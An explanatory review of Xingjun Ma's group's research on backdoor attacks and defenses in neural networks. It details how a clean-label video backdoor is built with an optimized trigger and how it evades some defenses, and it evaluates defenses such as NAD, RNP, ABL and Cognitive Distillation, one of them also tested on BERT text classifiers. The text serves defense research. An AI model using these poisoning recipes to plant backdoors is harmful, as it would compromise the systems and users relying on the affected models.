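# Xingjun Ma's research on backdoor attacks and defenses in deep learning

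## What is a backdoor attack, and how did Ma's group plant one in video classifiers?

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a picture into a probability for each possible class, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label, and training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to make the average loss on labeled examples small. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction to raise the loss on chosen examples, and defenders use it to make a network unlearn something. Attackers can also keep the weights fixed and use either method to change the pixels of an input.

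A backdoor attack works because a network will learn any pattern that helps it predict the label. The attacker alters a small share of the training examples so that a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses, appears together with one label, the target class. A network trained on these poisoned examples learns its ordinary task and also the link from trigger to target class. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, hardly changes, so a routine check doesn't reveal the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class when they carry the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) treats training on a poisoned dataset as two tasks, a clean one and a backdoor one. The training loss is the sum of a term for the clean examples and a term for the poisoned ones, and ordinary training minimizes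 both.

Three early attacks recur in later tests. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small patch onto training images and changed their labels. In their traffic-sign experiment, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack now known as Blend, which lays a faint second picture k, such as Hello Kitty or random noise, over the whole image x. The result is α·k + (1 − α)·x, with a small α. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption without label poisoning*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) introduced SIG, which adds a weak wave of brightness across the image and leaves every label unchanged.

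Xingjun Ma, a computer scientist at Fudan University, has published on backdoor attacks and defenses since 2020, first from the University of Melbourne and then from Deakin University. According to ML Anthology's *Ma, Xingjun*, the first author on most of these papers is one of three collaborators: Shihao Zhao on the video attack, and Yige Li and Hanxun Huang on the defenses.

### Why correct labels make an attack harder

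Anyone who checks the training data can see that a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that checking a small share of the data can reveal some of the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss. A clean-label attack avoids this kind of detection by adding the trigger only to examples that really belong to the target class.

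Correct labels also make the attack much weaker. A network has to learn the trigger in a mislabeled image because nothing else in the image explains the label. If a picture of a bird is correctly labeled, the network can learn from the bird and ignore the trigger. When Turner and colleagues tried the BadNets patch with correct labels only, the attack exceeded 50% success for just one class, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. SIG compensates by poisoning many images. On handwritten digits, its success fell quickly once Barni and colleagues poisoned less than 20% of the target class. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and still succeed less often.

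Turner and colleagues had a cleverer remedy. Before adding the patch, they altered each image slightly to make its natural content harder to learn. One method used a generative network to blend the image toward another class. The other used gradient ascent on the pixels to produce an adversarial perturbation. A person still sees a bird, but the network learns less from the bird and relies more on the patch.

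### The puzzle of the video dataset

Zhao, Ma and colleagues moved this attack from photographs to video in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (CVPR 2020) and found that it almost always failed. It succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only 1.1% of the time on UCF-101, a set of clips showing 101 human actions. In both cases they poisoned 30% of the target class and used a trigger covering about 1% of the picture.

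They blame four conditions: video's extra dimensions, high resolution, a "sparse" dataset with many classes and few examples in each, and correct labels. The labels were correct throughout their comparison, while the other three conditions varied between datasets.

| Dataset | Condition added to correct labels | Success of the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | sparse classes | 43.7% |
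| VOC2012-10 | high resolution | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | video | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | all three | 1.1% |

The datasets also differ in other ways, so the table does not isolate each cause. VOC2012 has only around 400 images per class, and Zhao and colleagues classify it as sparse, so its 25.2% may partly reflect scarce data as well as resolution. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) provide separate evidence on resolution in *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers*. They ran Turner's attack on larger photographs, with ten classes and about 1,000 training images per class, and got 15.0%. They retrained the model for only one pass through the data, which may have lowered the result.

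Video itself seems to be much less of an obstacle than one might conclude from the 1.1%. In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) dropped the clean-label restriction and poisoned 10% of the whole training set. BadNets, Blend and SIG then each exceeded 99% success on UCF-101. So even a fixed patch works on video if the attacker can change labels and poison many clips. Hammoud and colleagues relaxed both limits at once, so their result does not show which matters more.

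### A trigger that already points to the target class

The attack by Zhao and colleagues has two parts, and both start from a clean model that the attacker trains on unpoisoned data. The attacker therefore has to know the architecture of the victim's network and have access to the training data, but doesn't need to know other details of the victim's training.

The first part is the trigger. Earlier attackers picked an arbitrary patch and relied on training to give it a meaning. Zhao and colleagues instead optimize the patch until the clean model already takes it as a sign of the target class. Write x for a video from any other class, t for the trigger pattern, and m for a mask that equals 1 inside a small square in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else. The video with the trigger is

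x̃ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

and the attacker looks for the t that minimizes

Σᵢ −(1/l) Σⱼ yⱼ log hⱼ(x̃ᵢ).

Here l is the number of classes, hⱼ is the probability that the clean model gives to class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest. Only the target-class term of the inner sum remains, so each video contributes −(1/l) times the logarithm of the target-class probability. Minimizing the total raises that probability on videos from every other class.

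The clean model's weights stay fixed during this search. The square starts as random noise. At each of 2,000 steps, the algorithm picks ten videos at random, pastes the current pattern into them, computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's pixels, and shifts each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Zhao and colleagues call the pattern a universal adversarial trigger because it has to work on all the videos. It looks like a patch of colored noise that changes from frame to frame.

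The second part follows Turner's idea and weakens the natural content of the videos that will carry the trigger. For each of these the attacker seeks a perturbation η that maximizes a loss L(x + η), under the limit that no pixel value changes by more than ε = 16. Zhao and colleagues try two versions of L:

- The uniform version is highest when the clean model gives every class the same probability, so the video no longer looks like anything in particular.
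- The targeted version is highest when the clean model gives the video's own class a low probability. In practice this often pushes the model into a confident wrong answer.

The attacker then pastes the trigger onto the perturbed videos, keeps their correct labels, and puts them back among the clean ones. The poisoned videos give a network little natural content to learn from, but the trigger in their corner is a strong, consistent pattern. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger.

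### Thirty videos of eye makeup

The paper's main example targets ApplyEyeMakeup, the first class of UCF-101 in alphabetical order. The class has 71 clean videos and 30 poisoned ones, which make up 0.3% of the dataset. The trigger is a 20-by-20-pixel square that covers slightly under 1% of each 224-by-224 frame. The attacked network is I3D, whose filters span time as well as space. Without an attack, it reaches 91.5% accuracy on UCF-101.

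After training on the poisoned set, I3D assigned 82.2% of triggered videos from other classes to ApplyEyeMakeup, and its accuracy on clean videos did not obviously decline. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with nine other target classes. Success rates across all ten ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, while the earlier attack never exceeded 3.8%. A larger trigger worked better but was easier to see. The success rate was 61.2% with a 16-pixel trigger and 93.7% with a 28-pixel trigger.

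An ablation, which swaps out one component at a time, shows where the gain comes from. The table gives success rates on UCF-101, with 30% of the target class poisoned in every case.

| Trigger | No perturbation | Targeted | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random noise, different in each frame | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Optimized trigger | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |

The optimized trigger accounts for most of the attack's success, and the perturbations help only when combined with it. The same is true on HMDB-51, a second set of action clips, where the optimized trigger reaches 69.2% alone and about 81% with either perturbation.

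It is unclear how much of the 61.1% success rate comes from the backdoor itself. The trigger is designed to mislead a clean model, and a patch that misleads one network often misleads another with the same architecture and similar training data. Some of that success might therefore occur even on a network that was never trained on poisoned videos. The ablation cannot separate the backdoor's effect from the trigger's own effect because every setting it tests uses poisoned data. Luo and colleagues later used this overlap deliberately, designing triggers meant to have some success even before a backdoor exists.

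Poisoning does affect the outcome, because too much of it ruins the attack. Success stayed above 60% when between 20% and 70% of the target class was poisoned. It dropped steeply outside that range and was close to zero when the whole class was poisoned. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a network with no clean examples of the class learns almost nothing about the class's real features and relies on something more salient than the trigger. That may be the perturbation, since every training video of the class would then carry it and no test video does.

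The attack is also weaker on networks that use motion. Many video systems add a second stream that receives optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time on a network that takes ordinary color frames, 15.2% on one that takes only optical flow, and 54.7% on a combination of the two. The attacker optimizes the trigger's colors, and little of that pattern remains after the frames are converted to optical flow.

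### How well the attack resists defenses

The abstract describes the attack as resistant to state-of-the-art defenses, while the conclusion says "to some extent". The experiments support the conclusion's wording.

Zhao and colleagues tried three defenses. Data augmentation, which randomly crops, rotates or resamples the training frames and so may damage the trigger, reduced the attack's success rate to 56.3%. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model, class by class, for the smallest change that sends all inputs to that class, and reports a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. It missed the backdoor, as the infected I3D model stayed below the alarm threshold. Zhao and colleagues explain that the patterns the tool reconstructs affect the network's internal features much as their own trigger does, so the target class does not stand out.

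The third defense did far better, removing 28 of the 30 poisoned videos in the ApplyEyeMakeup class. It comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), in which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Mądry showed that poisoned examples tend to leave a trace in the features a network computes. Their method removes the examples in each class whose features are outliers, then retrains the network on the rest.

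The optimized trigger seems to make clean-label poison easier for such filters to detect. The filter caught 29 of 30 videos that carried only the trigger, compared with 12 of 30 that carried only the perturbation. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that clean-label poison is supposed to be hard to filter because the altered examples lie close to genuine ones. A trigger strong enough to dominate the network's decision also moves the poisoned videos well away from the clean ones.

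Zhao and colleagues reply that the attack needs few poisoned videos, since it still succeeds more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. This doesn't seem to answer the problem here, because 1% of the whole dataset is about 100 videos, roughly the size of the entire class, and 1% of the class is a single video. The figure also comes from their earlier experiment on poisoning rates. A direct test would retrain on the filtered class, with its two remaining poisoned videos, and measure the success rate again. The filter would probably have stopped most of the attack.

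Another criticism was that the attacker needs access to the clean training set, which Li, Wang and colleagues called impractical in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (2023). Their own attack spreads a faint trigger across a video's frames, but it returns to mislabeling the poisoned videos. *Narcissus* (2022) showed that a clean-label attack on images can work without the full training data. It needs only representative examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set.

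*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), presented at the ECCV conference, introduced a second attack that makes its trigger inconspicuous in a different way. The trigger is a reflection like those that glass casts in ordinary photographs.

The 2020 puzzle has since reappeared in newer models that outline objects in video. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that BadNets had a success rate below 5% on these models, while an attack built for them reached 95.3%. Attacks now extend to models that generate video. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BadAction*, used a short sequence of camera movements as the trigger and froze the generated scene in 91.0% of cases.

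## Can a backdoor be removed from a model that already has one?

Many people use networks that someone else trained, either by downloading them or by paying a company to train them. A defender in this position has the finished model and a small set of trusted clean examples, called defense data, but does not have the poisoned data or know the trigger or the target class. The defender tries to lower the attack success rate while losing as little clean accuracy as possible.

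### Why finetuning and pruning fall short

The obvious remedy is finetuning, or training the model a little further on the defense data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explained why this often fails. The neurons that respond to a trigger tend to have an activation, or output, of zero on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it, so finetuning on clean data does not change these dormant neurons. In their tests, finetuning reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recognizer and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector. It completely removed a backdoor from a face recognizer, so presumably not every backdoor relies on dormant neurons.

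Finetuning with a higher learning rate (larger training steps) can remove more of a backdoor, but it also damages what the network has already learned. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) finetuned backdoored networks on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 0.01, the Blend attack still succeeded 47.2% of the time. With a rate of 0.02, it succeeded only 10.2% of the time, but the average loss of clean accuracy over six attacks rose from 3.5 to 7.0 points.

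If dormant neurons carry the backdoor, the defender could instead delete them. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons in one late layer by their average activation on clean inputs and pruned the least active first, stopping when clean accuracy began to fall. They then designed an attack that defeats this defense. The attacker prunes the dormant neurons first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and puts the pruned ones back as decoys, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the decoys.

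The Fine-Pruning defense prunes a model and then finetunes it. Pruning removes a backdoor that sits in dormant neurons, and finetuning can alter one that shares neurons with the clean task. Against ordinary attacks, it reduced the attack success rate to 2% on speech but only to 28.8% on traffic signs. Ma's group later got much worse results with Fine-Pruning, with average attack success rates of 67.0% and 56.5% in two sets of tests. The method examines only the last convolutional layer, where Ma's group suspects that clean and backdoor neurons are heavily mixed.

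### Matching the attention of a finetuned copy

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses finetuning as a first step. In its method, NAD, the defender finetunes a copy of the backdoored model on the defense data, then freezes the copy's weights and uses it as the teacher. The original model is the student. The defender trains it on the same clean images, both to classify them correctly and to concentrate its activity in the same parts of each image as the teacher does.

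A convolutional layer produces a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid showing how strongly one filter, a small block of weights, responds at each position. To get an attention map, NAD squares the activations and adds them up over all channels at each position:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Here Fᵢ is the grid for channel i. NAD then treats the map as a vector and divides it by its length, so that only the distribution of activity matters and not its overall strength. Write a_T for the teacher's normalized map at some depth in the network and a_S for the student's. The student minimizes

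classification loss + β · Σ ‖a_T − a_S‖,

where the sum runs over three depths and the weight β sets how much the matching counts.

Suppose a channel has just two positions, one on the object and one on the trigger, where the teacher's activations are 3 and 1 and the student's are 1 and 3. Squaring gives (9, 1) and (1, 9). Both vectors have length √82, or about 9.06, so the normalized maps are roughly (0.99, 0.11) and (0.11, 0.99). The distance between them is about 1.25. Without squaring it would be 0.89, so squaring increases the student's penalty for attending to the wrong place. This example is simplified, since the defender has no images with the trigger and NAD compares the maps only on clean ones.

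A teacher with some of the backdoor left can produce a student with less of it. Li and colleagues explain that finetuning has already weakened the teacher's response to the trigger and strengthened its response to ordinary objects, and that the squared maps amplify this change. They also argue that adding up the channels helps suppress backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate. This can't be quite right for a neuron that stays at exactly zero, because the derivative of a² is 2a, which is also zero. The argument works better for neurons that clean images activate weakly. Still, the summing clearly matters, because BadNets succeeded 98.4% of the time when they matched the raw channels one by one, compared with 3.8% when they matched attention maps.

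In one BadNets test, one pass of NAD over the defense data cut attack success to 1.4% but also cut clean accuracy to 47.3%. After five passes, clean accuracy was back at 81.6% and attack success was only 4.2%. NAD seems to disrupt the network badly at first and then rebuild it from clean data, which doesn't teach it the backdoor again. However, the teacher still has traces of the backdoor, and a student that trains too long starts to copy them. Li and colleagues therefore end training when accuracy on held-out clean images stops improving.

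### How well NAD works

The main test covered six attacks on a small network, WRN-16-1, and used 5% of the training data as clean defense data. The Trojan attack derives its trigger from the network itself, and Reflection is the 2020 attack by Ma and colleagues. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Finetuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.8% |
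| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| Turner's clean-label attack | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 9.2% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% |
| Reflection | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 3.2% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 67.00% | 7.22% |

NAD lowered average clean accuracy by 2.66 points, slightly less than finetuning did. But it needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With 1% instead of 5%, attacks still succeeded 35.93% of the time on average after NAD.

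Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which moves the BadNets patch from the corner to the center of the image. The object is usually there too, so attention to the trigger looks much like attention to the object. The strongest version of this attack still succeeded 90.8% of the time after finetuning, compared with 5.8% after NAD.

One objection is that they set β separately for each attack, while a real defender doesn't know which attack took place. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, since a larger β always weakened the backdoor in their tests. A defender can follow this rule with clean data alone. But the 7.22% average comes from β values chosen for each attack, so a defender following the rule may do worse.

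NAD's average was higher in the group's own later papers. Li and colleagues reported 20.40% in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, later in 2021, and the group's 2023 paper on neuron pruning gives 13.65%. These figures aren't directly comparable because the test conditions changed. The 2023 test used twelve attacks, a larger network (ResNet-18), and 1% clean data. With the same share of clean data, NAD scored 35.93% in the original paper, so the choice of attacks and network matters a great deal.

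In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticized NAD for comparing the teacher's and student's maps only at the same depth and ignoring how maps at different depths relate to one another. Their alternative, Attention Relation Graph Distillation, also makes the student match the distances between the teacher's maps. In their test with 5% clean data, it reduced average attack success from 87.53% to 2.41%, compared with 5.70% for NAD.

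Xia and colleagues' result for plain finetuning is more damaging to NAD. Finetuning alone brought attack success down to 6.29%, so matching attention maps added almost nothing. With 1% clean data, NAD had slightly lower attack success than finetuning (6.38% against 7.78%) but much lower clean accuracy (64.1% against 76.0%). This may be partly because they finetuned for ten more passes after the ten that produced the teacher. Two of their attacks were also weaker to begin with. Even so, the large gap between finetuning and NAD in the original paper seems to depend on how thorough the finetuning is.

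### Finding backdoor neurons by unlearning the clean task

Two years after NAD, the group returned to pruning. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, start from the difficulty that a defender without the trigger can't look for backdoor neurons directly. Their method, RNP, first makes the network forget the clean task and then observes which filters get in the way when it tries to recover. It has three steps:

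1. The defender unlearns the clean examples by gradient ascent, changing all the weights θ to raise the classification loss on the defense data. This stops when accuracy is down to random guessing, which is 10% for ten classes. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
2. The defender freezes θ̂ and gives each filter a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All the values start at 1. Gradient descent then adjusts only these values to minimize the loss L(f(x; m ⊙ θ̂), y) on the same clean examples.
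3. The defender returns to the original model, with weights θ, and prunes the filters that ended up with low mask values.

The second step has to be coarser than the first, because a recovery that could change every weight would simply reverse the unlearning and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues say that the limited recovery forces the network to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. A simpler explanation may be that recovery mainly turns down the filters that push the network toward the target class, since the network tends to assign every image to that class after unlearning. Recovery can only turn filters down because the mask values start at their maximum.

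Experiments on a network with a BadNets backdoor support the need for this asymmetry. When both steps worked on individual weights, or both on whole filters, the backdoor features hardly changed. Coarse unlearning followed by fine recovery cleared them from the deep layers but not the shallow ones. Both steps are also necessary. Recovery without unlearning left the attack success rate at 100%, while skipping recovery and pruning straight after unlearning removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 40.5%.

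Li and colleagues describe backdoor filters as those whose mask values fall close to zero, but their BadNets results look less clear-cut:

| Prune filters with mask values below | Filters pruned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 93.40% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

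No filter fell below 0.2, and the backdoor survived until the cutoff reached 0.7. The method seems to depend on the ranking of the filters rather than on a clean split between zero and one. The defender can't see the attack success rate, so Li and colleagues raise the cutoff until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points. Here that rule gives a good cutoff. The 41 pruned filters, which they call neurons, are under 1% of the 4,810 that Wu and Wang count in ResNet-18.

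### RNP's results and limits

With 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, RNP reduced the average success rate of twelve attacks from 96.34% to 5.03%. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. The strongest earlier pruning method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, reduced the attack success rate to 14.25%.

Wu and Wang, who proposed that method, found that if one slightly scales each neuron's weights up or down, in whichever direction hurts accuracy most, a backdoored network starts predicting the target class even without a trigger. The defender learns a mask that keeps the network accurate under such changes, then prunes the neurons with low mask values. In Wu and Wang's own tests with 500 images, this reduced the success rate of five of six attacks to below 1%.

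Much of RNP's advantage over Adversarial Neuron Pruning comes from one attack, which makes poisoned images resemble the target class in the network's internal features. This attack still succeeded 74.75% of the time after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, compared with 1.80% after RNP. Without it, the average success rates would be about 8.7% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 5.3% for RNP, a smaller gap than in the headline figures. RNP did better on nine of the twelve attacks.

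Li and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker trains the backdoored network to match the activations of a clean one, so that its backdoor neurons stand out less. This attack succeeded 13.22% of the time after RNP and 24.81% after the older Adversarial Neuron Pruning. In the second, the attacker runs RNP, perturbs the neurons it identifies, and finetunes the network on clean data. The success rate was 18.09% after RNP and 54.01% after the older method, so an attacker who knows about RNP can still succeed fairly often.

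More defense data can make RNP worse. When RNP used 10% of the training set instead of 1%, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on two attacks that alter the whole image. Li and colleagues suspect that these attacks' triggers resemble clean features, so that more unlearning leads RNP to prune clean neurons. For now, a defender with plenty of clean data would do better to use only a little of it with RNP.

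Low poisoning rates are a more serious problem. When BadNets poisoned 1% of the training set, RNP cut the attack's success rate to 5.29%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.67% to 84.80%. With 250 poisoned images, or 0.5%, clean accuracy dropped to 56.32%, and finetuning afterwards restored it only to 77.29%. Li and colleagues think that backdoor neurons are harder to distinguish from clean ones when the trigger is rarer. Such low rates are realistic, since the 2020 video attack poisoned only 0.3% of its dataset.

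Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, offer evidence that such mixing is common. They removed filters one at a time and found many whose removal hurt both the clean task and the backdoor. A method that deletes whole filters must lose some accuracy in these cases. They also reran RNP on ten attacks with 1% clean data and reported an average attack success rate of 7.60%, although the ten results they list average 5.8%. Both figures are close to the RNP paper's. But an attack that uses an image's style as its trigger kept a 25.67% success rate, compared with 4.61% in the RNP paper.

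RNP also works less well on EfficientNet, a compact architecture with few redundant neurons, where it removed the BadNets backdoor but reduced clean accuracy from 76.74% to 65.62%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RNP has no theoretical guarantee against future attacks.

### Using the unlearned model to find the backdoor

The unlearned model from RNP's first step tends to predict the target class for every image, so the defender can use it to identify which class the attacker chose. In the RNP paper, this method found the target class every time for ten attacks. Neural Cleanse, which searches class by class, found it 15% of the time for SIG and never for the attack that imitates internal features. Running the same search on the unlearned model raised these rates to 100% and 90%.

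Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Expose Before You Defend*, built a general defense on this idea. The defender first exposes the backdoor by suppressing the clean task, then passes the exposed model to existing tools that reconstruct triggers, flag suspicious inputs or prune neurons. Neural Cleanse, for example, then searches only the exposed class instead of every class. They also extended the tests from images to text, with six attacks on classifiers built on the language model BERT.

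They tried four ways to expose a backdoor: unlearning, finetuning on randomly mislabeled clean images, pruning the neurons that matter most for clean accuracy, and perturbing the weights to raise the loss. They scored each by the gap between attack success and clean accuracy, divided by attack success, with both rates averaged over the exposure process. A score near 1 means that the model has lost the clean task but kept the backdoor. Over ten image attacks, unlearning averaged 0.92, weight perturbation 0.88, mislabeled finetuning 0.76 and pruning 0.64.

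Li and colleagues also treat an exposed target class as a sign that the model has a backdoor. This is harder to support than naming the target class in a model already known to have one. The unlearning stops when accuracy reaches 10%, and a clean ten-class model that gives the same answer for every image also scores 10%. The test's reliability therefore depends on how often it flags clean models that have gone through the same unlearning.

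## Can poisoned examples be found, and a clean model trained on poisoned data?

Many developers train their own networks on data they collect from the web or buy from a supplier. They control the training but don't know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are. Without a trusted clean set, they need some sign that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Ma's group has tried two: how quickly the network learns an example, and how little of an image it needs to make its prediction.

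### Isolating what the network learns fastest

Anti-Backdoor Learning, or ABL, rests on two observations. First, when Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks in turn, the average loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs, or passes through the data. Second, the poisoned examples usually share one target class, so the defender only has to break the link between the trigger and that class.

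Deleting the images with the lowest loss after a few epochs doesn't work. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and the strongest attacks need only 50 or 100 of them. If the defender waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. ABL therefore widens the gap before isolating anything. Write ℓ for the loss on one example and γ for a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. The two stages minimize:

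- Stage 1: the average of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ over all examples
- Stage 2: (the average of ℓ over the remaining examples) − (the average of ℓ over the isolated examples)

The sign is +1 above the threshold and −1 below it. An example with a loss of 1.2 contributes +1.2, and gradient descent lowers its loss as usual. An example with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, so training raises its loss towards 0.5. This keeps the loss on clean images from falling to zero. Poisoned images get the same push, but their loss drops so fast that they still end up below the threshold. When Li and colleagues tested this on BadNets, all of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the threshold.

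Training lasts 100 epochs. After the first 20, the defender sets aside the 500 images with the lowest loss from CIFAR-10's 50,000, although 5,000 are poisoned. In the formula, unlearning starts right away, but in the experiments Li and colleagues first trained on all the data for 60 more epochs to recover clean accuracy, then unlearned the 500 images in the last 20.

Removing the 500 isolated images is not enough, because the other 4,500 poisoned images still plant the backdoor. When Li and colleagues retrained a network without the 500, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Unlearning can work because all the poisoned images train the same link into the network, so raising the error on some of them weakens it for the rest. The formula also gives the 500 isolated images as much weight as the other 49,500 together, because each of its terms is an average. The 4,500 poisoned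 images left in the larger group make up only one eleventh of it.

### How well ABL works

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, compared with 20.40% for NAD. ABL did worst against a composite attack, which builds its trigger from ordinary features of existing classes and still succeeded 29.81% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate because both mix the trigger into the background. That may explain why Blend still succeeded 16.23% of the time, but SIG's success rate fell to 0.09%.

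The next table shows attack success after ABL as the poisoned share of the whole training set grows. The defender isolates 1% of the data in every case. The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image.

| Share poisoned | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.01% | 3.16% | 8.58% | 13.36% |
| 10% | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
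| 70% | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

ABL still works fairly well when half the data is poisoned, but at 70% it largely fails against the Blend and Dynamic attacks. Li and colleagues argue, reasonably, that nobody should train on such a dataset.

The abstract also claims that ABL matches the performance of training on clean data, but the reported accuracy is lower. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 84.76% with ABL, compared with 89.12% for a model trained on clean data and 83.55% for undefended training on the same poisoned data. ABL trailed clean training by 2.6 points on traffic signs and 3.1 points on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When the CIFAR-10 data contained no poison, ABL reached 88.41%, so using it as a precaution lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points.

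In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) replaced the two stages with a second classifier on the network's early layers. This classifier traps suspected poisoned examples so that their labels can be corrected during training.

### Measuring how little of an image the network needs

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, look for a different sign. Their method, Cognitive Distillation or CD, finds the smallest part of an image that leaves the network's output unchanged. Write x for the image, f(x) for the network's raw class scores, and m for a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. A random color δ replaces whatever the mask removes:

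x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

CD then searches for the mask that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α·‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m).

The first term keeps the scores the same. In the second, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, so the search removes every pixel the network doesn't need. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring mask values and keeps the mask smooth. The weights α and β balance the three terms. The search takes 100 steps and draws a new δ at each one. If it turned the removed pixels black instead, it could remove dark pixels with little effect on the scores, even when those pixels matter.

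CD flags an image as poisoned if ‖m‖₁ ≤ t. To check inputs to a finished model, the defender computes masks for some trusted clean images and sets

t = μ − c·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their mask sizes and c controls the sensitivity. A defender who is cleaning a training set has no trusted images and has to choose t from the distribution of all the masks.

Suppose each picture has 1,024 pixels and the trusted masks add up to 300 on average, with a standard deviation of 80. With c = 1, the threshold is 220. A horse picture with a mask that adds up to 290 passes. If the same picture carries a trigger in one corner and the network's prediction depends only on that corner, the mask might add up to 15, and CD flags it. But a low c causes false alarms. If clean mask sizes follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean images also fall below 220.

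Huang and colleagues found small masks for small triggers, as expected, but also for eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. To check that the rest of the trigger was unnecessary, they kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05, restored the original pixels elsewhere, and trained new networks on the result. This reduced the eight triggers to about 40% of the image, yet the full triggers still activated the new backdoors about as often as before. Huang and colleagues conclude that a network learns only the simplest part of a trigger that predicts the target class.

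### How well CD detects poison

Huang and colleagues tested CD on 12 attacks, six architectures and three datasets, with 5% of the training set poisoned. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned image a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector would reach 100%. CD averaged 96.45%, compared with 84.62% for the next-best method and 83.61% for ABL's loss-based isolation.

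AUROC can overstate how well a detector works when poison is rare, because even a low false-alarm rate may flag more clean images than there are poisoned ones. The area under the precision-recall curve is a stricter measure because it accounts for the share of flagged images that are poisoned. By this measure, CD averaged 76.78% and ABL 36.35%, while guessing would give about 5%. The comparison is a little unfair to ABL, which only needs to be right about the 1% of images with the lowest loss and doesn't have to rank the whole dataset.

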